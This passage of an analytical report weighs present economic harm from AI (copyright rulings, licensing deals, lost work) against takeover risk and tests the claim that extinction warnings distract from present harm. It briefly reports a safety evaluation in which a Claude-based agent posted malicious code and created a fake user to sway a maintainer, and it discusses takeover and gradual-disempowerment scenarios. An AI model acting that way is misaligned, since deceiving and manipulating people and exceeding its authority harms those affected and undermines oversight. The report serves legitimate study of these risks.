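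Judges also disagree about whether lost licence fees count as harm. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the trial judge in the original Ross judgment counted harm to a potential market for AI training data. Chhabria refused to count lost fees in the Meta case because the reasoning would be circular, since authors lose a fee only if the law already entitles them to charge one. If other courts side with the Ross judge, authors could show harm without proving that they had lost any readers.

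The Ross ruling protects Thomson Reuters' income, but the company doesn't have to share any of it with the editors who wrote the headnotes.

### What licensing deals pay

Some AI companies pay for training material without waiting for court rulings. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's deal with News Corp, the Journal's parent company, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, expected more than $75 million from AI deals that year.

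How much AI licensing income writers receive depends on their contracts. Newspapers usually own what their staff write, so an American reporter generally has no automatic right to a share. In France, where the law entitles journalists to part of certain payments for the reuse of news, Le Monde shares a quarter of its AI licensing income with its journalists. Some of Taylor & Francis's academic authors complained that the publisher had licensed their work without asking them.

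In late 2024 HarperCollins asked some authors to let Microsoft train on their books for three years. Microsoft would pay $5,000 per book and the author would get half, or about $830 a year. That would be welcome extra income for a novelist, but it could not replace the advertising work that had been paying her rent. Deals like this also favour people with a back catalogue, because a beginner who has lost her first commissions to AI has little to license.

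### Consent and payment, or open access

Creators' organisations argue that AI companies should ask permission and pay for creators' work, because the systems built from it compete with creators for customers. In a brief supporting Thomson Reuters, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity and several unions claimed harm from direct substitution, lost licence fees and market dilution. The licensing deals support part of their case by showing that AI companies can pay when they have to.

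Developers reply that a model learns general patterns from books and doesn't republish them. They also argue that free access to training material benefits the public. Ross said its tool had "radically promoted scientific progress" and widened access to justice, according to Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) reported that Ross later argued that fair use for AI training was vital to national security.

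Their more practical worry is cost. At the HarperCollins price, a three-year licence for the 482,460 books in the Anthropic settlement would cost about $2.4 billion. The richest AI companies could perhaps afford that, but a university or a start-up could not, so compulsory payment might leave the market to a few large firms. Not all writers want compulsory payment. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the Ross ruling as harmful to fair use. The group speaks for authors, many of them salaried academics, who care more about wide access to their work than about payment.

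The British government at first favoured AI developers, proposing in December 2024 to let companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Of those who answered its online questionnaire, 88 per cent wanted companies to need a licence in every case and only 3 per cent backed the government's plan, though creators had the most reason to reply. In its March 2026 report on copyright and AI, the government dropped its preference for the opt-out plan but did not commit to a new law.

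British creators therefore still rely on existing law, which is hard to use against a company that trains its models abroad. In its case against Stability AI, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its main claim over training because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court ruled that the finished model was not itself an illegal copy of Getty's photographs. Getty obtained permission to appeal that point.

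## Arguments for attending to present economic harm, and the replies

Most people on both sides agree that lost livelihoods matter and that a catastrophe would be unacceptable. They disagree about which problem should get more of legislators' time and research funding. Those who want more attention on economic harm argue that the harm is already happening, that remedies exist, that the losses fall unfairly on particular workers, and that AI companies benefit when the public worries about extinction instead.

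### Observed harm and possible catastrophe

Present economic harm can be documented, for example by invoices showing that a translator's rate has fallen, but nobody has ever seen an AI takeover. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues rely on this contrast in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They accept that a superintelligent AI, one better than people at almost any mental task, could in principle cause human extinction. But they consider this too unlikely to be a global priority, and they list AI's effects on workers among the documented harms that deserve attention first. They point out that governments similarly spend little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is improbable and other problems are more pressing.

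The usual reply appeals to expected value, the size of a possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Richards and colleagues compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it outweighs every other problem.

But the reply also works with finite numbers. About 8 billion people are alive today. If a takeover would kill one in ten of them, a measure that cut its probability by a tenth of a percentage point would save 800,000 lives on average. A cut of only a ten-thousandth of a percentage point would save 800. The answer therefore depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much anyone can do about it.

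Some researchers think a catastrophe is likely and close. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who developed the technique of training AI on human ratings and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and run the world, and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. A week later he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

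Richards and colleagues wrote when superintelligence seemed much further away. Christiano now sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down, and cites hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced in about a month. He also described a safety evaluation in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code online. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that the agent then created a fake user to persuade the person in charge of the software that its request was reasonable. This incident was far from a takeover, but it gives the warnings some basis beyond conjecture.

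Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, object to such probabilities because an expert's 10 per cent is a personal judgement about something that has never happened, whereas a coin's chance of landing heads comes from repeated trials. They also suspect that this method favours risks that are easy to model. A slower route to disaster, such as one in which rights violations weaken democracies until they can't cooperate in a crisis, may get less attention even if it is just as plausible.

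These are good reasons not to treat Christiano's 10 per cent as a measurement, but calling the risk negligible is also a personal judgement. Economic harm is also less certain than it appears when contrasted with catastrophe. Translators' lower rates for post-editing are well documented, but economists still can't say how much AI has contributed to the fall in young people's employment.

### Remedies that already exist

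Governments and unions already have ways to deal with lost income. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) recommends better unemployment insurance, retraining, collective bargaining, compulsory disclosure of training data, and royalties for the people whose work trains AI. But no one knows how to control a superintelligence. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of working. An official with a limited budget might reasonably spend it on lost income, which she knows how to reduce.

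However, the existing remedies are weaker than this suggests. The screenwriters' contract protects the fees of people whom studios hire but doesn't require studios to hire anyone, and copyright gives an illustrator no claim for a lost commission. Royalties would also be hard to calculate. Hazra and colleagues favour a method based on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing joint earnings. It pays each person the average amount their contribution adds across every order in which the contributors could have joined.

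Suppose a model trained on Ann's books alone would earn $60, one trained on Ben's alone would earn $40, and one trained on both would earn $120. Ann's books add $60 if they come first and $80 if they come second, so she receives the average of $70 and Ben receives the other $50. With two authors, this requires comparing four possible training sets, including the empty one. With 20 authors there are more than a million, and the Anthropic settlement alone covers 482,460 books. Any real scheme would need approximations, which authors and companies would dispute.

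Some measures against catastrophe are also fairly ordinary. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training methods until they can protect those methods from theft, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. This is mostly a computer security problem, although he admits that few people agree with him about the pause. Even where the technical problem is much harder, a small chance of success may be worth pursuing if the harm is large enough. Knowing how to reduce economic harm is therefore a good reason to act on it, but not enough to rank it first.

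### Fairness to workers and benefits to buyers

Most people who lose income to AI do not profit from it. Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender argue in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that AI companies took artists' and authors' work without paying for it. Contractors do repetitive and often traumatic work for low pay, labeling disturbing material so that models can avoid it. Hanna and Bender write that employers also dismiss people from stable jobs and then rehire them for less to correct the software's output.

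If a client finds a better translator, the old one loses income, but nobody has wronged her. Her complaint is stronger if the competitor is a system that a company built from her own translations without asking. But human translators also learn from one another's published work without paying, as Judge Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren implies, so the strength of her complaint depends heavily on whether training a machine is morally like teaching a person. Loi and colleagues add that benefits to others cannot simply outweigh a violation of somebody's basic rights. If they are right, a large gain to customers would not be enough to justify violating hers.

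The gain to customers may well be large, though, and it is the main objection from people who think both sides worry too much. Suppose 100 small businesses buy logos at $200 each. AI cuts the price to $50, and another 200 businesses now buy one too. The original customers save $15,000. If the most that each new customer would pay is spread evenly between $50 and $200, the new customers gain an average of $75 each, or $15,000 in total. Designers lose at most $20,000 of income, and have time for other work. The customers could repay the designers' whole loss and still be $10,000 better off.

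Many customers of cheaper services are not rich. A tenant who could never afford a lawyer can now get help with a letter to her landlord. Hanna and Bender distrust such promises and liken language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toys that give random answers to questions. That comparison is much less accurate now that the best agent can complete two fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Still, a tenant may not be able to tell good legal advice from bad.

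History also gives some grounds for optimism. Hazra and colleagues acknowledge the economist David Autor's argument that automation can raise demand for labour by increasing output, and the economic historian Joel Mokyr's evidence that the Industrial Revolution displaced artisans but created whole new industries. But an artisan who lost his trade at 50 may have gained little from jobs that appeared when he was 70, and the customers in the logo example have no obligation to compensate the designers. Both points support compensating people who lose out, not forgoing the cheaper services. Hazra and colleagues largely agree. They would rather support workers and license training data than slow AI down, because slowing it might only move its development elsewhere.

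Fairness is not a reason to put economic harm ahead of catastrophe either. Most of the people who would die in an AI takeover, including illustrators and translators, had no say in building the technology.

### Who benefits from talk of extinction

Critics have often suspected that AI companies' warnings of extinction serve the companies' own interests. Hanna and Bender call the warnings hype that directs regulators towards imaginary scenarios. According to Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru regards them as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* similarly complains that governments focus their political energy on speculative future systems.

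Loi and colleagues explain why a company might find such warnings convenient. Its profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. Either way, concern about a distant superintelligence costs the company little now, whereas a rule requiring it to pay every author whose work is in its training data would cost it money this year.

In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) distinguish the evaluation of a risk from the politics of discussing it. A company that sells burglar alarms has a motive to say that burglary is rising, but anyone can check this against crime figures. Motives matter more when listeners have to trust the speaker because they can't check the claim, as is partly the case with forecasts about superintelligence. It is therefore sensible to give less weight to unsupported claims by an AI company's chief executive,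 but not to dismiss evidence because the executive also cites it.

Interests also do not divide neatly between the two sides. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who introduced Christiano in Toronto, left Google so that he could talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company. Christiano is asking AI companies to stop work that they profit from. On the other side, Nick Clegg argued for concentrating on AI's current problems when he was Meta's president of global affairs, and one of Richards's co-authors is a vice president at Google. Artists' associations have an obvious interest too, but a motive alone does not discredit a warning, since nearly everyone who gives one has some motive.

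### The distraction argument in premises and conclusion

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct three arguments, often made in the press, against the view that AI poses an existential risk. One is that extinction would require human failings such as carelessness, so society need only work on those. Another is that people would have several chances to stop a dangerous AI before it could harm them. The third is the distraction argument, which they set out roughly as follows.

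1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to propose laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harm that AI does today.

**Conclusion:** Talk of existential risk distracts from dealing with the harm that AI does today.

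The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so Swoboda and colleagues test the premises. For each effect named in the first premise, they ask whether it has happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harm. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success more simply explains both the investment and the worry about existential risk. AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who usually played risks down. California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

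They also reject the second premise, because attention to one risk need not reduce attention to another. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs may exist.

The paper's examples show that politicians still acted on present harm, but not whether they would have done more without the warnings. A law on deepfakes also does not protect an illustrator's fees. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a pause in large AI experiments. His motive does not show that the paper is wrong, just as a company's motive does not show that its warning is wrong.

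A critic could also give up the list of effects and argue more directly.

1. Legislators, funders and journalists have limited attention for AI.
2. Warnings of catastrophe take attention that present harm would otherwise have received.
3. That attention would do more good if it went to present harm.

**Conclusion:** People should give less attention to catastrophe and more to present harm.

Richards and colleagues defend the first premise by pointing out that governments pass only so many laws a year and that researchers can't study every risk at once. But the second premise does not follow from the first. A legislature might have planned 100 hours of hearings on AI, all about present harm, and then decided to spend 40 hours on catastrophe. If it still holds 100 hours in total, it spends 40 fewer on present harm. If warnings about catastrophe lead it to hold 150, it spends 110 on present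 harm, 10 more than it had planned. Only evidence about coverage, funding and legislation can show which case is closer to what has happened.

Such evidence could not establish the third premise, which compares how much good the same effort would do in each area. Someone who accepts Christiano's estimate could agree that his warnings take time away from illustrators' problems and still think the time is well spent.

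### Policies for both concerns

Many researchers reject the choice between near-term and long-term concerns. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, an early paper in this debate, calls the perceived disconnect between the two a mistake.

Hazra and two colleagues want AI safety to include the future of work. One of them is Chakrabarty, who led the experiment with models tuned on authors' books. The three argue that the field concentrates on misuse and extinction, although the greatest immediate risk may be that people lose control over their working lives. They want researchers to consider displaced workers when designing automated systems and the benchmarks that test them.

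Preventing job losses is harder for AI companies than other safety work. A developer can stop a model from helping to make a weapon and lose few customers, but it sells the model's ability to do paid work. Calling job losses a safety problem does not remove that conflict of interest, so governments and unions would probably still have to do most to prevent them.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose that the two camps cooperate without settling their differences. They borrow the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement from constitutional law, in which people support the same policy for different reasons. Such agreements suit urgent problems where the deeper disagreement is unlikely to end soon, and one helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. Stix and Maas contrast nanotechnology researchers, whose public quarrels in the early 2000s may have weakened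 their influence, with the scientists who agreed to oppose anti-ballistic missiles and helped bring about the 1972 treaty.

Stix and Maas suggest four areas for cooperation: norms for publishing research, military AI, disinformation, and protection from manipulation and surveillance. They don't include employment, though they expect the effects of job automation to grow. A plausible addition would be a requirement that AI companies disclose what they train on and how much of their own work they hand to agents. Authors could use the training disclosures to claim payment, and safety researchers could use the disclosures about agents to judge how much people still supervise AI development.

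Stix and Maas warn that such agreements can break down when circumstances change, or can be too vague to require anything. Almost everyone could sign a statement that AI should benefit workers, including people who disagree about paying for training data. Some policies also conflict. Hazra and colleagues want AI models and their training data to be open, partly to weaken the largest companies, but Christiano wants companies to guard their models and methods more closely. A government would have to choose between those aims or decide which models each should apply to.

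Sætra and Danaher suggest that both camps use ordinary risk management, which ranks risks by likelihood and impact and matches the response to each. Their analogy is a chemical company that must prevent spills this year while preparing for changes that could end its whole business. A competent board would not ask its managers to choose between the two. It could also assess a risk and decide to tolerate it, so listing extinction as a risk would not commit anyone to spending heavily on it.

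They doubt that this will satisfy critics who see talk of existential risk as itself political. Bender has said that the people who raise it are not natural allies of those who work on present harm. Loi and colleagues go further, arguing that real dialogue is impossible while one side includes the value of countless future lives, because no present harm could compare. That is a fair objection to some philosophers, but not to everyone who fears a catastrophe, since the calculation of 800,000 lives above counted only people alive today.

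### How lost work could become lost control

Economic harm and catastrophe may not be separate problems. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of society without any AI seizing power. In their view, economies, governments and cultures now serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people to function. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumers account for nearly 70 per cent of spending. Businesses make what people want because people have money, mostly from work. Governments have reason to educate and listen to citizens whose taxes and labour they need.

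If AI does most of the work, those reasons weaken. A government funded by taxes on AI companies needs its citizens' goodwill less. Companies that grow rich from automation can use their money to influence voters and laws in favour of automation, which makes the change harder to reverse. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on investments or state benefits but have little say in decisions. In the worst outcome, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path from displaced labour to people who can't meet their basic needs.

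This is also Kulveit and colleagues' answer to the point that past technologies raised living standards. Looms and calculators took over narrow tasks, so people could move to work that machines couldn't do. AI might eventually do nearly all mental work, which would leave people less work to move to. In one simplified model they present, wages rise for a time as automation spreads and then collapse before it is complete. If that model is right, healthy wages today would not rule out a later collapse.

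The 2023 Hollywood strikes are a good example of the influence workers could lose to AI. Writers and actors won limits on AI because studios could not make films without them. If studios could, the same strike would put little pressure on them. But the strikes also suggest that payment and influence need different protection. A royalty scheme could replace a novelist's lost income without giving her any power to halt production by refusing to work.

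Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover, with accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a moderate shock causes an irreversible collapse. Economic disruption is one of those harms, along with manipulation, surveillance and loss of trust. Widespread unemployment might, for instance, leave a country too divided to respond to a serious cyberattack.

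The evidence so far falls far short of either account. The shortfall of young workers in American payroll records amounts to roughly 1 per cent of all jobs, and AI may have caused only part of it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also objects that both accounts describe how each harm reinforces the others but give little attention to the possibility that people might organise, strike or vote to reverse the trend. This possibility only partly reassures him, because he thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause serious social conflict.

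Kulveit and colleagues expect people to resist, but think competition will defeat them, because companies and countries that keep humans in charge will lose to those that don't. The dispute is therefore partly about when resistance can work. Strikes and votes can change the outcome while employers and governments still need people, so anyone persuaded by this argument has reason to act on job losses early, even if they are small.

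### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call normal even though both changed society profoundly. They reject the view of AI as a separate species that might take over. In a presentation of the same argument, Narayanan distinguishes between the invention of an AI method, the products companies build with it, and the slower process of people adopting those products and reorganising their work. A model can therefore improve much faster than workplaces change.

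Much of the employment evidence fits this view. Using Copilot for six months reduced the time office workers spent on email but did not change the length of their meetings, and pay in Danish workplaces with chatbots had not clearly changed by the end of 2024. If change continues at that pace, governments will have time to adapt labour law and training. But AI agents may shorten that time, because a company can give them a whole job without first persuading its staff to work differently.

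Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as the main defence against catastrophe, and warn in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that drastic measures to control superintelligence could make matters much worse. A reviewer in the legal journal Jotwell points out that this warning does not apply to laws on present problems such as displaced workers. Their view therefore supports attention to economic harm without requiring anyone to dismiss the risk of catastrophe altogether.

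*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people's wish that it were true. This argument from motive is no better than the others. A more serious objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and do not estimate probabilities. A house has no fire in a typical year, but its owner still buys insurance. Even if AI will most probably develop as they expect, there could still be the 10 per cent risk that worries Christiano.

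## Whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention from present harm

The distraction argument depends on the claim that warnings of catastrophe cause people to pay less attention to present harm. Researchers can test this on individual readers by showing some of them alarming headlines. They can't easily run such an experiment on a legislature, a foundation or a newsroom, so the evidence on institutions comes from records of laws, grants and elections.

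### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 of them American and 1,500 British. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read five about its present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that style would not differ between groups.

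Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of present harms, compared with the control group.

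| Rating of present harms | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment. A simple average of the two impact results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. The headlines may therefore have made present harms seem very slightly less serious, but a large effect is unlikely.

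Job losses were among the present harms that worried participants most, along with bias and misinformation. But the estimates cover present harms as a group, so concern about jobs could have changed differently from concern about bias.

The experiments also tested people under easier conditions than legislators face, because a survey respondent can rate every harm highly, while a committee has limited time for hearings. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings, which do force a choice, but used the ratings to test for distraction. All participants, including the control group, had also lived through a year of extinction warnings before the first experiment, so the five headlines shown to the other groups may have told them little new.

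A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that the experimental result is evidence against a simple form of distraction in individuals but does not show how institutions set agendas and allocate funding. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Hoes also limited her claim, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

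### Laws, searches and grants in 2023

Around the end of 2023, a researcher in AI governance looked for wider signs that warnings of catastrophe were drawing attention from present harm. Such warnings had multiplied that spring, when Geoffrey Hinton left Google and the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The researcher was closer to the people worried about catastrophe than to their critics. The review covered five kinds of evidence, and the researcher considered none conclusive on its own.

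President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement, and members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights and deepfakes. Britain's AI Safety Summit that November was better evidence for the critics, because three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe. The organisers replied that other national and international processes were better suited to problems such as mass automation. But YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that Britain's Trades Union Congress warned the prime minister that week not to lose sight of "here and now" threats to jobs. In YouGov's polling, 18 per cent of Britons said AI first made them think of risks to humanity's survival, while 50 per cent thought first of everyday matters such as jobs. The summit's priorities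 therefore differed from the public's, which an experiment on newspaper readers would not show.

In a statistical model of Google searches, interest in existential risk mostly had no clear link to interest in present harms or the people who work on them. Copyright, the topic closest to creative workers' incomes, was an exception. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright, other things being equal. Yet copyright searches rose overall after the warnings, and people look up copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. The reviewer admitted that the model probably omitted some shared causes of these searches.

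Prominent advocates of work on present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the wave of warnings of catastrophe as before it.

The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. The previous grant, in 2021, was $570,000 over five years, so the annual amount nearly quadrupled. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. These sums make a sudden collapse in funding implausible, but foundations can take more than a year to change priorities. Grants to campaigners against bias are also weak evidence about funding for research on translators' pay.

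**Environmentalism.** Concern about climate change might have distracted governments from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. The share of deaths linked to air pollution has fallen over three decades, but it might have fallen faster without that concern. The reviewer did not resolve the comparison.

The reviewer found some reason to think that the warnings had not yet reduced attention to present harm, but came to regard the question as unimportant. They thought that people who agreed about the size of each risk would have little left to argue about, and that the debate over distraction was keeping people from discussing how large the risks were.

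This argument is persuasive for a funder choosing between causes, but less so for an association of illustrators deciding whether to campaign alongside AI safety groups or compete with them. To decide, the association needs to know whether legislators who take up either catastrophic risk or present harm neglect the other, but it doesn't need to settle how likely extinction is.

### Did both worries grow?

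By autumn 2026 both worries were widespread in the United States. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own, so not everyone worried about survival had a takeover in mind. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent held that view.

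Worry about jobs has risen. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 71 per cent of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. An earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share expecting fewer job opportunities had risen from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026.

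Worry about extinction has been less steady. YouGov (2023) found 46 per cent of Americans concerned that AI would end the human race. YouGov (2025) put the figure at 37 per cent in March 2025 and 43 per cent that June. Between August 2024 and June 2025, the share of workers who expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48 to 31 per cent. The changes in worry about extinction and in expectations about jobs cover different periods, so they don't clearly show that one distracts from the other. The share of workers worried about losing their own job or hours also stayed at about 35 per cent from 2023 onwards.

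Political differences offer a slightly better comparison. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026, concern about extinction rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44 per cent. If fear of extinction displaced worry about jobs, liberals should now worry less about jobs than conservatives do, unless they worried much more to begin with. But a Pew Research Center survey listed in Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) found that Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI's impact on jobs.

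Even so, two worries can both grow while one slows the other's growth. Suppose better AI would have raised the share of people worried about jobs from 56 to 76 per cent, but talk of extinction distracted some of them and the share reached only 70. The warnings would have lowered the share by six points even though both worries grew. The more capable agents of 2026 could also have increased both fears without either affecting the other. Distrust of AI companies could have done the same among Democrats.

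American opinion is also a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, more adults felt positive than negative about AI (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

### Worry without priority

Voters who worry about AI do not necessarily make it a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters that summer. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent of all those polled named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both. People who expected extinction were therefore about as unlikely as anyone else to prioritise AI. Since so few of them did, their fear is unlikely to have crowded out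 their other political demands.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about nearer harms such as lost jobs. If groups worried about catastrophe follow this advice, their campaigns will draw more attention to employment.

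Candidates of both parties in the 2026 midterm elections campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Hendrix (2026) observes in *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* that candidates could no longer avoid taking a position on AI and data centres. The campaigns are good evidence that talk of extinction did not keep jobs out of politics, though a candidate can promise to protect jobs without planning any law to protect them.

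### What legislators spend their time on

Plans for the Congress that meets in January 2027 are so far mostly about issues other than employment or catastrophic risk. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the technology investigations that members have said they will pursue. Its subject headings include chips, data centres, surveillance, Elon Musk's companies and the industry's ties to the White House. It has no heading for employment or catastrophic risk, although the broad one for AI companies and policy could include both. Democrats are also preparing many bills on AI systems and data centres, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). An illustrator who wants a hearing on lost commissions may face more competition for attention from an inquiry into Nvidia than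 from one into superintelligence.

UNESCO gave some attention to creative workers' incomes when it warned about lost revenue. But it can only advise governments, so its warning is a weaker sign than a law would be that these incomes are a priority.

Counts of state bills by subject are a more direct measure. In the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), employment accounts for 9.6 per cent of that year's state AI bills, more than AI safety (5.4 per cent) and the most advanced models (2.9 per cent) combined. But the Forum treats employment as one of several settings in which AI helps make important decisions about people. Most of these bills therefore concern matters such as the use of AI in hiring, and would not help a translator whose agency has cut her rate.

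MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counts fewer than 200 state AI bills in 2023, more than 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. If about 8 per cent of the 2025 bills concerned safety and advanced models, roughly 1,100 dealt with something else, over five times the total for 2023. Legislators' attention to AI clearly grew, so one subject could gain attention without taking it from another.

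But hearings, votes and negotiations with the governor take far more time than introducing a bill. Nearly 100 of the about 1,200 bills were on catastrophic risk and would have had to compete for that time, and some succeeded. In 2026 Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to pass a law on catastrophic risks from advanced models, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Legislators gave chatbots more attention, with close to 100 bills in 34 states and at least a dozen new laws.

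State legislators also face federal pressure. A federal task force now challenges state AI laws in court, and Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) suggests that such federal efforts may have reduced the number of states passing AI laws. A state that drops a bill on displaced workers may therefore be doing so to avoid a lawsuit, regardless of its legislators' views on extinction risk.

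### Better tests of displacement

A stronger test would compare legislatures that took up catastrophic risk with similar ones that did not. Researchers could count the hours of hearings and the number of laws on pay and job losses in California, New York and Illinois, before and after each state began work on its law on advanced models. They could then subtract the change in other states. A relative fall would be evidence that catastrophic risk had drawn attention from present harm. If there were no relative fall, the result would be harder to interpret, because states that are keen to regulate AI probably pass more laws of every kind, and three states is a very small sample.

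Newsrooms would be easier to study, since warnings are published on known dates. If a newspaper usually publishes ten articles a week on AI and jobs, but only six a week after a prominent extinction warning, the warning may have displaced four a week. Comparing newspapers that covered the warning heavily with those that barely mentioned it would help separate its effect from that of other news.

For research funding, the most useful records would be each foundation's grants by subject over many years. They would show whether a foundation had moved money from labour research to work on catastrophe. Totals for the whole field would also include new donors who care only about extinction and would never have paid for a study of illustrators' incomes. Because of those donors, the totals could show money for catastrophic risk growing much faster than money for labour research even if no labour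 researcher had lost a grant.
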